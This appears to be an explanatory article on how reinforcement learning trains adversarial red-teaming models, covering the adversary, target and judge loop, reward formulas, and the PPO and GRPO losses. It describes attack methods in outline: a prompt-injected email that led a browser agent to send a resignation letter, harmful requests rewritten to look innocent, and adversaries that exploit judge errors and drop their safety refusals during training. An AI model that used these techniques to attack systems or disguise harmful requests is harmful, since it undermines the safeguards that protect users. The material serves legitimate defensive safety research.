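# How reinforcement learning losses and rewards train adversarial agents

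## The training loop of adversary, target model and judge

An adversarial agent is a model that developers train to make another model fail. If the other model is a chatbot, the failure might be insulting a user or leaking a phone number. Deliberately searching for such failures is called red teaming, and for years it mostly meant paying people to think up awkward questions. People are good at this, but their cost limits how many failures they find and how varied those failures are. A language model can write half a million questions for the price of the computing time, but most of them don't cause a failure. Developers therefore train the model with reinforcement learning, which scores its many attempts and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

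### One attempt through the loop

An early experiment, from February 2022, shows the arrangement in its simplest form. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to draw offensive replies out of another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights). The adversary was a second copy of Gopher.

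In one attempt, the adversary wrote a question, such as "If you were invisible, what would you do?", and the chatbot answered. A smaller network, the judge, used the exchange to estimate the probability that the answer was offensive. The training algorithm turned that probability into a reward and adjusted the adversary's weights, making similar questions more likely after a high reward and less likely after a low one. The chatbot was a frozen target, meaning that its weights never changed.

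The adversary writes its question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities. This probability distribution, given the text so far, is the policy. The term comes from older reinforcement learning, where it meant the rule a robot or game player uses to pick its next action. For language models, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, the network is the policy, and people use the two words interchangeably.

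The judge produces the reward, which is the number that training is meant to raise. The 2022 design also allows the judge to be a few lines of code that look for a social security number in the reply. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a current loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that tests the guardrails (filters on what enters and leaves a model) around financial chatbots. Its judge is a language model for some goals and a fixed text-matching rule for others. Each round produces twelve attacks for each of four goals. All 48 go to the target, and the judge scores each response between 0 and 1 for how well it complied with policy. The reward is one minus that score. The program then discards near-duplicates and failed measurements, updates the adversary once and reloads it for the next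 round. The loop runs for 50 rounds.

An adversary trained only on the reward could drift into writing gibberish that scores well. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the adversary from before training, called the reference model, and add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the adversary's token probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as common practice for keeping the attacks close to natural language.

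The usual headline result is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful or the share of attack *goals* for which at least one attack succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the two can differ. An attack that has a 1% chance of success per try against a target has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries against the same target. The percentages from the 2022 experiment are shares of attacks, with one reply per question.

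### Why the adversary learns from scores alone

Neural networks ordinarily learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a tiny change in each weight would have changed that error. This requires every step between weight and error to be smooth, but the adversary's loop includes steps where words are drawn at random. If training raises the probability of the word "invisible" from 0.30 to 0.31, the adversary still draws either that word or another one, so there is no slightly changed question whose effect on the target model could be measured. The target model's reply is drawn in the same way. The target or the judge may also be a black box, such as a commercial service that returns text but whose weights are private, or a rule that has no gradient at all.

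Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, met the first of these obstacles when they trained a text generator against a second network that graded its output. They solved it by treating the generator as a reinforcement learning policy, and adversary training does the same. The adversary's average reward is the sum, over all the texts it could write, of each text's probability times its expected score. The adversary's weights affect the probabilities but not how the target and judge would treat a given text, so the score can enter the calculation as a plain number. The algorithm multiplies this score by the gradient of the adversary's own log-probabilities, which it can always compute. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that the score need not be differentiable in the text, or even continuous. In the bank's loop, the training step uses only stored attacks and stored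 rewards, and never calls the target or the judge.

The drawback is that a low score shows only that a question did badly, not which word to change or in what direction. The estimate of the right update therefore varies a lot from batch to batch, and training needs many attempts.

Someone who has the weights of both the target and the judge can sometimes do better than reinforcement learning. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, replaced the discrete sampling of each token with Gumbel softmax, a smooth approximation that is in effect a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary. This let them backpropagate from a safety classifier through the target to the prompt. With an added term that favoured realistic wording, 62% of their prompts were both unique and successful, according to an independent classifier that saw only the responses. The figure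 was 12% for a reinforcement learning adversary and also 12% for the gradient method without the realism term, so gradients alone were not enough. The prompts were six tokens long and the training responses four, much shorter than a conversation. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning is used here less for its efficiency than because it doesn't need the weights of the target or judge.

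Long tasks are another reason to use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversary that attacks a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions planted in material that the agent reads. It may take tens or hundreds of the agent's steps to see whether an attack has worked, and reinforcement learning works reasonably well with such late and infrequent rewards.

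### What the adversaries are for

The loop's immediate use is to find failures before outsiders do. In the 2022 experiment, some of the chatbot's offensive replies repeated a joke about dyslexic people. Perez and colleagues found the joke 546 times in the training data, from which a developer could delete it. They also suggested blocking certain phrases, adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's instructions, and training the chatbot to make its original bad replies less likely.

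That last suggestion has since become a main purpose of the work, with the adversary's successful attacks used as training data for the target. In OpenAI's browser project, the adversary found an email that caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks the adversary had found and released it to all users.

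By July 2026 the company was running the loop at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary whose training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. The adversary generated attacks for training GPT-5.6 and also tested the trained model, succeeding in under 4% of attempts in one exercise. That figure deserves some caution because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same adversary. In a more independent test, GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set written by people, a count that includes a human inspector's correction of one grading error.

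### What the 2022 adversary learned

Perez and colleagues first gave Gopher a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million questions. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used supervised learning to fine-tune the adversary on 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the reply was offensive, and any text without a question mark received a fixed reward of −3.

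The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. It classified a reply as offensive if it gave that label a probability of 0.5 or more. The experimenters ran the training with three KL penalty weights, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Each weight is the penalty's share of the total loss, and the reward term makes up the rest.

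The experimenters measured diversity with Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, and Self-BLEU applies it within a single set. They compared each question with 1,000 others from the same method and took the score of the closest match, so a high value means that the questions resemble one another. The table also gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique, and it includes a row for questions that people were paid to write.

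| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised warm start | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

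At the strongest penalty, the adversary succeeded more often than the warm start with hardly any more repetition, and it roughly matched the paid people. Lowering the penalty by 0.05 doubled the success rate but removed most of the variety. At the weakest penalty, the adversary drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

The failures found by the untrained generator already included a question about becoming invisible, so training did not invent this attack. When the chatbot's replies mentioned invisibility, the judge marked 46.3% of them as offensive. The trained adversary's overall rate was similar, at 42.3%, which is about what one would expect if it had found one productive subject and asked about little else. Although the untrained method was weak, the 18,444 failures it found were arguably more useful to a developer who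 wants to know what is wrong with a chatbot, because they covered many subjects.

Attacks are still repetitive after four years of progress. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, finds that they become less varied during training, and that this happens sooner when the target is frozen.

The 42.3% also depends on a judge that makes mistakes. The classifier agreed with human labels 84.5% of the time on its own test conversations. It had also learned a bias from its training data, where the human provocateur always spoke first and was 3.5 times as likely as the chatbot to be offensive. When the experimenters used it to rate the adversary's questions, it labeled 3.5 times too many of them offensive, until they put a "Hello" before each question so that the question no longer opened the conversation. Even a small error rate matters when failures are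 rare. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies will give a 3% success rate against a chatbot that never fails. Training makes the problem worse because the adversary learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In the gradient experiment, the basic method had a 71% success rate when measured by the classifier used for training, but 33% when measured by a larger independent classifier. Stronger judges still make mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that Opus 4.8, a 2026 frontier model, labeled attacks as causing violations that had not happened.

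The adversary had also been used against only one chatbot, Gopher. Its questions about invisibility worked on Gopher, with that model's particular training data and instructions, but Perez and colleagues did not test whether they would work on other models. They expected that some would, since adversarial inputs often transfer between models. But when Wallace and colleagues trained an adversary without also training its target, it improved mainly against that target, did worse against models it had not been trained on, and was more likely to settle into a single style of attack.

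## Choosing what the adversary is rewarded for

The reward formula largely determines what kind of attacker developers get. The adversary that attacked Gopher converged on questions about invisibility because they scored well and it earned no extra reward for covering other subjects.

### The scale of the score

The simplest reward is 1 if the judge counts the attack as a success and 0 if it doesn't, so the average reward is the attack success rate. This reward works poorly at the start of training, when nearly every attack fails. Gopher's untrained question generator drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. If an algorithm learns by comparing eight such questions with one another, there is a 74% chance that all eight fail. They then all get the same reward, which gives no information about which question came closest to succeeding.

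Many judges produce a probability, r, that the reply was harmful, and using r as the reward solves this problem. A reply rated 0.2 now gets a higher reward than one rated 0.02, although both attacks failed. Perez and colleagues instead used −ln(1−r), where 1−r is the judge's probability that the reply was harmless.

| Judge's probability r | Flag (1 from 0.5 upwards) | r itself | −log(1−r) |
|---|---|---|---|
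| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.61 |

For replies that look harmless, the log reward is almost the same as the plain probability, but it grows much faster as the judge's probability approaches 1. Each time the gap between that probability and 1 shrinks tenfold, the log reward grows by 2.30, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9. An adversary that already succeeds nearly every time therefore still has a reason to look for more blatant failures, whereas the plain probability would give it very little reason to and the flag would give it none.

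The log form also lets an unreliable attack match or beat a reliable one on average reward, if its successes are extreme enough. Suppose one attack always draws replies rated 0.9, while another draws a reply rated 0.99 half the time and a harmless one otherwise. Under the plain probability, the reliable attack averages 0.90 and the unreliable one about 0.50. Under the log form, both average 2.30.

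The log form makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because it gives the largest rewards to replies the judge rates closest to 1. A harmless reply that the judge mistakenly rates 0.999 earns 6.91, three times the reward for a real failure rated 0.9. If the judge makes such mistakes, the log form rewards the adversary more for finding them.

### Conditions on the attack and the reply

A high score from the judge is of little use if the attack is not the sort of text the developers wanted to test. The 2022 experiment therefore gave a fixed reward of −3 to any text without a question mark. On the log scale, a question that drew a harmless reply earned about 0, so a text without a question mark always scored worse than any question. The penalty was the same size as the reward for drawing a reply rated 0.95.

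Malformed output has to earn less than a valid but useless attempt, and designers don't always ensure that it does. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write hard mathematics questions and gave it 0 for any question without the required opening and closing markers. But a well-formed question could also earn 0, for instance by being far too easy, so a malformed question scored no worse than a useless one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a later system with a similar design, gives malformed output −1 or less and everything else at least 0.

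Conditions on content are harder to write than conditions on format. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that gives its adversary a specific harmful goal for each attack. A judge, GPT-4.1, gives the target's reply three grades from 0 to 10, for how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is a × (c + d) / 200, which lies between 0 and 1.

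Multiplying by the grade for matching the goal keeps the reward low for off-topic replies. Suppose a reply is harmful and detailed but has almost nothing to do with the goal, so it gets a 1 for matching the goal and a 9 and an 8 for the other two grades. Averaging the three grades would give it 0.60 out of 1, but the formula gives it 0.085. With a 9 for matching the goal, it would have earned 0.765.

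Harm and detail, however, are added together, so a high grade for one can offset a low grade for the other. A reply graded 10 for relevance, 0 for harm and 10 for detail still earns 0.5. That may help early in training, when getting the target to engage at all is progress, but it also means the average reward can rise without the replies becoming more harmful.

This formula scores only the reply, so the adversary gets no direct feedback on its own writing. It might drift from its assigned goal to an easier one, or write something incoherent that happens to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore added a second score, with the same structure, for the attack itself. They multiply faithfulness to the goal by the sum of coherence and compliance with the prescribed attack strategy, so an attack that abandons the goal scores close to zero even if it is fluent.

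They also found that in longer conversations, the adversary often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the target to answer it. This is understandable, since language models mostly learn to answer requests. Grades alone did not handle this failure, so a rule now sets the attack score to zero if the text contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, section headers or numbered lists.

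Adversaries that write out their reasoning before they attack need a third score, because models with safety training tend to recognise the task as adversarial while reasoning and insert disclaimers or refusals. This score multiplies the adversary's commitment to the task by the sum of conciseness and faithfulness, so it is nearly zero for a model that decides against the attack. In one training run the score started near zero, and the adversary stopped censoring itself after about ten steps. Once the algorithm has put the three scores on a common scale, the score for the target's reply has a weight of 1 and the other two have 0.5 each, so the two scores for the adversary's own writing together count as much as success against the target.

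When an attack takes several messages, training also has to determine how much credit each message gets. If the adversary gets one reward at the end, an ineffective second message receives the same score as an effective third one. AdvGRPO instead scores the reply to each message and treats each turn as a separate training example. Its training conversations last up to three turns and stop early if a reply scores above 0.9. A message that provokes a refusal gets a reward near zero, even if the conversation later succeeds.

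That rule can also give too little reward to useful early messages. An innocuous opening message may be what makes the third one work, but it earns little because it draws an innocuous reply. AdvGRPO partly corrects for this, since its attack score for conversations covers all the adversary's messages together, including how well they build on one another. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) addresses the problem more directly. It describes a system that learns to estimate how much reward the rest of the conversation is likely to bring, and adds that estimate, slightly discounted, to the reward for the current turn. If an opening message earns 0 but leads to an estimated reward of 0.7 on the next turn, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the opening message worth 0.63.

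Belaire and colleagues also subtract the harm score of the adversary's own message from that of the reply. (Their formal definition uses the classifier's probability of "safe", which would reverse the sign, but the text treats the score as a measure of harm.) A reply rated 0.8 earns a reward of only 0.1 if it follows an abusive message rated 0.7, but 0.7 if it follows a mild message rated 0.1. A harmful reply to a mild message reveals more about the target, and a filter on incoming messages would be less likely to stop the mild message. The 2022 experiment suggests that this penalty is needed, because the share of the generator's questions that were offensive rose from 2.3% before training to as much as 19% after reinforcement learning.

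Belaire and colleagues divide the reward for a message among its tokens. They mask some of the tokens and estimate how much the outcome changes, so that the tokens with the largest effect receive most of the reward.

### Zero-sum rewards and swapped goals

If the target is also learning, it needs its own reward. An obvious choice is the adversary's reward with the sign reversed. Game theorists call this zero-sum because the two rewards always add up to zero.

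*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system built around a zero-sum reward. One language model plays both the adversary and the target. The adversary starts from a seed prompt, which is either a harmful request, such as one for a program that deletes government files, or a benign request that resembles it, such as one for a program that reads public government files. It rewrites the harmful request to look innocent, or the benign one to look suspicious, and the target replies. A classifier then judges whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

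These labels determine two reward terms. The harm term goes to the adversary if the reply is harmful and to the target if it isn't. The refusal term goes to the target if it refuses a harmful request or answers a benign one, and to the adversary otherwise. Without the refusal term, a target could win every round by refusing every request. The table counts each term as one point and shows the adversary's total, which is the negative of the target's.

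| Request | Reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Adversary's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the adversary disguises the request for the deleting program and the target writes the program, the adversary earns both points. If it makes the request for the reading program look so alarming that the target refuses, it gains one point for the refusal but loses one because the reply was harmless, for a total of 0. It would have scored −2 if the target had answered, so training also favours attacks that provoke needless refusals.

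Both sides also gain reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public message, and lose reward if they don't. Only the adversary has a faithfulness term, which is positive if the rewritten request has the same label, harmful or benign, as its seed. Without this term, the adversary could turn every benign seed into a harmful request, and the target would get no practice at telling the two apart.

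A penalty like this discourages unfaithful attacks but doesn't rule them out. If every term is worth one point, an adversary that turns a benign seed into a harmful request and gets a harmful answer earns 2 − 1 = 1, the same as one that stays faithful and provokes a needless refusal (0 + 1 = 1). When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained the adversary alone against a fixed target, its faithfulness fell markedly despite the penalty.

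A zero-sum game is attractive because it comes with a theorem. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, then the target gives a reply the judge considers safe to every prompt. To see why, consider a prompt that still draws an unsafe reply, worth −1 to the target. The adversary could send that prompt every time and hold the target to −1. But the target could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

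The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and it covers only the zero-sum terms. To include the format and faithfulness terms, Liu, Jiang and colleagues reinterpret them as rules about which policies each side may use, but penalties enforce such rules exactly only in the limit as they grow without bound. One of the rules also forbids the target to refuse benign requests, which excludes the refuse-everything policy that the proof uses as a fallback. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a target that refuses harmful requests and safely answers benign ones, which is roughly what the training is meant to produce.

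Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object on more practical grounds that a zero-sum reward makes the adversary's task too easy. In their system, AdvGame, the adversary and target are separate models, and the judge compares two attempts instead of scoring one. The target should comply with a benign request and deflect a harmful one by offering safe information on a related subject. If the adversary's reward is the reverse of the target's, the adversary wins whenever the target does this badly. Gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection, so the adversary can win on every kind of request by confusing the target into writing nonsense. The target would then learn to stay coherent under strange inputs, which is not the skill its developers wanted.

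Their remedy is to swap the two goals. They reward the adversary when the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. To earn this reward, the adversary has to make the target mistake one kind of request for the other. Nonsense from the target no longer helps, because it is a poor example of either compliance or deflection.

AdvGame is also stricter about faithfulness. If only one of two attacks changes the meaning of its seed, that attack loses the comparison regardless of the target's reply, which closes the loophole in the one-point example above. If both attacks are unfaithful, the judge picks between them at random.

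The gibberish argument is convincing for a judge that grades the quality of a deflection or an answer, as AdvGame's does. It is less convincing for Self-RedTeam, whose classifier would presumably label nonsense as harmless and not a refusal. According to the table, those labels earn the adversary 0 on a harmful request and −2 on a benign one. On half of the prompts, that is better for the adversary than a refusal, but it is always worse than a harmful answer. Paulus and colleagues report a safer target than Self-RedTeam's on most of their tests. But AdvGame also differs in its separate models, its pairwise judge and its training algorithm, and the main ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) don't isolate the effect of the swap.

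AdvGRPO has the same problem, except that nonsense benefits the target rather than the adversary. On harmful requests the target's reward is one minus the adversary's, which looks zero-sum in the same way. A reply that doesn't match the goal earns the adversary zero, so the target gets a perfect safety score. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit this by making half of each of the target's training batches benign requests, for which its reward is relevance multiplied by detail. They also give the target zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, to stop it from evading the judge by switching language.

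### Rewards that keep tasks solvable

A chatbot can always reply safely by refusing. But some adversaries design a whole task for the target, such as a maze or a mathematics problem, and they can win by making the task impossible. The target's failure then exposes no weakness and gives the target nothing to learn from.

The standard reward comes from robotics and games. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to build mazes for a target agent to navigate. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, allied with the adversary, that attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the second agent's score minus the target's. This difference is called regret because it approximates how much better the target could have done. If the maze has no solution, both agents score zero, so the adversary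 gets no reward.

Four invented mazes show the effect. Both agents score 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so their average scores are success rates.

| Maze | Target's success | Second agent's success | Failure reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Short maze | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Long maze | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

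An adversary rewarded only for the target's failure (one minus the target's success) builds the maze with the walled-off goal. If its reward is regret instead, it builds the long maze, which the target usually fails and the second agent usually solves.

In training, the adversary and second agent both try to raise regret while the target tries to lower it. As the target learns to solve the long maze, regret on that maze shrinks and the adversary has to look for harder ones. If the score includes a bonus for speed, regret is also higher on the easier mazes among those the target fails, because the second agent finishes them faster. This produces a curriculum that starts near the target's current ability and gets harder as the target improves.

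Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. On the Labyrinth maze, agents trained against an adversary rewarded for regret succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those whose adversary was rewarded purely for the agent's failure and none for those trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. They also trained a simulated hopping robot against adversaries that pushed on its joints, gradually increasing how hard the adversaries could push. At full strength, the failure-reward adversary drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. The regret adversary could push just as hard but left the task possible.

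Regret depends on how good the second agent is, so a solvable maze that neither agent has yet learned to solve scores 0, just like an impossible one. The way Dennis and colleagues estimated regret also gives the adversary some reward for tasks of middling difficulty. To reduce noise, they let both agents try each maze several times and subtracted the target's average score from the second agent's best. Suppose the two are equally able and each succeeds half the time. With four tries, the second agent has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 although neither agent is better. If both always succeed or always fail, the estimate is 0.

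R-Zero rewards its adversary only for middling difficulty, and needs just one solver. The adversary writes a mathematics question, and the solver answers it ten times. With no answer key, the program treats the most common answer as correct and calculates p, the share of answers that agree with it. The reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6, nine earn 0.2 and ten earn nothing. Applied to the target's success rates on the four mazes, the same formula gives 0.2, 1, 0.4 and 0, so the short maze would earn the most, whereas the long one earned the most under regret.

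Such a reward suits an adversary whose tasks will train the solver. It would be a poor choice for finding a chatbot's failures, since an attack that worked every time would earn nothing.

R-Zero's version has a weakness because p measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. An ambiguous question can split the answers as a difficult one does, and it earns the full reward if half of them match. Huang and colleagues therefore filter the questions before training the solver on them, keeping only those with three to seven matching answers, partly because very low agreement often means the question is badly posed. Without the filter, the solver's average fell from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning tests and from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics. But the filter can't remove an ambiguous question if its number of matching answers falls within that range.

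Training the adversary helped the solver. A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 42.6 in mathematics before training, 45.0 after practicing on questions from an untrained adversary, and 49.9 after practicing on questions from a trained one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the trained adversary's advantage over the untrained one was smaller, 53.7 against 52.1. The smallest model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three, and then both got worse. One likely reason is that harder questions make the majority vote less reliable. VentureBeat reported that the share of correct labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

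Two related systems bring in outside information. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model invent coding tasks that should teach it as much as possible, and checks solutions by running the code, so the score doesn't depend on a vote. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the question writer a few human examples and selects tasks of medium difficulty from both human-written and machine-written pools.

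J-Zero rewards the adversary for difficulty and filters out impossible tasks in a separate step. It covers tasks with no single right answer, where a judge scores each of the solver's attempts between 0 and 1. The adversary's reward is again based on difficulty, calculated as one minus the average score, with deductions for repetition. The program then trains the solver on the tasks with the most widely spread scores. Suppose every attempt at an impossible task scores 0.05. The adversary earns 0.95, but the program discards the task because the scores have no spread. If four attempts at another task score 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the adversary earns only 0.5, but the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the program is much more likely to select the task.

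Chu and colleagues justify this selection by citing a proof that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower limit on how much the solver can expect to improve by training on it. For tasks that the solver either passes or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is now the solver's true success rate. The variance is greatest when p is one half, which is also where R-Zero's reward peaks. However, the program can select only from the tasks the adversary writes, and the adversary's own reward does not discourage impossible ones. In their experiments the solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, so the adversary evidently kept writing useful tasks, though Chu and colleagues attribute the sustained improvement mainly to updating the judge in every round.

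## Turning the reward into an update of the adversary

Whatever reward the developers choose, it gives each attack a number, which the training algorithm uses to slightly adjust each of the adversary's weights. The algorithm does this by reducing a loss, a formula whose value falls as high-reward attacks become more likely. Developers use several losses, and nearly all of them start from the same short calculation.

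### From average reward to a gradient

Write x for an attack, π(x) for the probability that the adversary writes it, and R(x) for the reward it earns on average. The adversary's overall average reward, J, is then

J = Σ π(x) R(x)

The gradient ∇J lists how much J would change for a tiny increase in each of the adversary's weights. Since the weights don't affect how the target and judge treat a given text, R(x) is a constant:

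∇J = Σ R(x) ∇π(x)

This is exact but useless as it stands, since nobody can add up all possible texts. The way out is a rule from calculus: the derivative of ln π is the derivative of π divided by π. Rearranging gives ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇ln π(x), and so

∇J = Σ π(x) R(x) ∇ln π(x)

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its attack, so the sum is an average over the attacks the adversary writes. An algorithm can estimate this average by sampling a batch of attacks from the adversary, multiplying each attack's reward by ∇ln π(x), and averaging the results. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

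The logarithm also simplifies the gradient calculation. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so ln π(x) is the sum of their logarithms, and backpropagation through the adversary's network gives the gradient of each one. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the target or the judge. Even if the target is also learning, the algorithm treats it as fixed while updating the adversary. Paulus and colleagues include this in their losses by marking the steps that generate text with "stop-gradient".

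A toy case shows that the estimator is correct on average but noisy. Suppose the adversary can write only two questions, A and B, and has a single weight z, with the probability of A equal to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 the two are equally likely. The reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The estimated change in z is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40 when A is drawn and 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30 when B is drawn. The average is +0.05, which is correct, since A is slightly better and z should rise slightly. But single estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35, seven times that average. It takes 49 attacks to bring the typical error of their mean down to 0.05, the size of the gradient itself.

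### Baselines and the critic

The scatter arises because both questions earn a positive reward, so the algorithm makes whichever one it draws more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 from each reward fixes this. Drawing A now gives 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05, and drawing B gives (−0.1) × (−0.5) = +0.05, so every draw gives the right answer. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. With real adversaries the variance never falls to zero, but the same principle applies. An attack should become more likely only when it does better than expected.

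Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as b doesn't depend on which attack the adversary drew. The subtraction adds −b Σ π(x) ∇ln π(x) to the average gradient. This equals −b Σ ∇π(x), or −b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

A single number is a crude baseline, since a half-written question may already look promising or hopeless. The 2022 experiment on Gopher used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the adversary is the actor and a critic predicts the final reward from the text so far. If the critic predicts 0.4 before some token and the finished question receives a reward of 1.5, that token gets an advantage of +1.1. If the prediction has risen to 1.4 just before the last word, that word gets only +0.1, so most of the credit goes to the words written before the prediction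 rose. A poor critic makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the critic's prediction for a token uses only the text before that token.

The critic takes extra memory and must itself be trained. Perez and colleagues built theirs as a small network on top of the adversary's layers, and they froze the first 64 of those 80 layers to fit the training into memory.

### The clipped ratio

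REINFORCE allows one step per batch. Its formula averages over attacks by the current adversary, and after one step the current adversary is a slightly different one. This is wasteful when every attack costs a call to the target and another to the judge. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several steps on the same batch and corrects for the mismatch with a ratio, calculated for each token:

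ρ = (token's probability now) / (its probability when the adversary wrote the attack)

The algorithm tries to raise ρA, where A is the advantage. At the first step ρ is 1 and the gradient of ρA is A ∇ln π, which is REINFORCE with a baseline. The correction becomes unreliable as the ratio moves away from 1, so PPO limits what the algorithm can gain from moving it:

loss = −average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

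The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. The usual ε is 0.2, giving an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The minus sign is there because optimizers minimize. Taking the smaller of the two products has a lopsided effect:

| Advantage | Ratio | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller one | Does the gradient still act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes, it raises the probability |
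| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Yes, it lowers the probability |

Once a token in a good attack is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely doesn't lower the loss any further. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient is still nonzero and pushes it back.

Clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one less strictly than people often say. On the first step every ratio is exactly 1, so nothing clips, however large the step. An algorithm that takes one step per batch therefore never clips, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that clipping in AdvGRPO starts to matter on the second pass over a batch. Even then, clipping only removes the incentive to push a token's ratio past the limit. The same weights set the probabilities of all tokens, so a step taken for one token can carry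 another's ratio well past 1.2. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if each of 50 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole attack becomes about 9,100 times as likely. Finally, the ratio compares the new policy with the adversary at the start of the current update, so the allowance resets with every update.

### Group advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipped loss and drops the critic. The adversary writes a group of K attacks for the same goal, and the group supplies its own baseline:

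A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Every token in an attack gets the same advantage. The example below shows the advantages for a group of 16 attacks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
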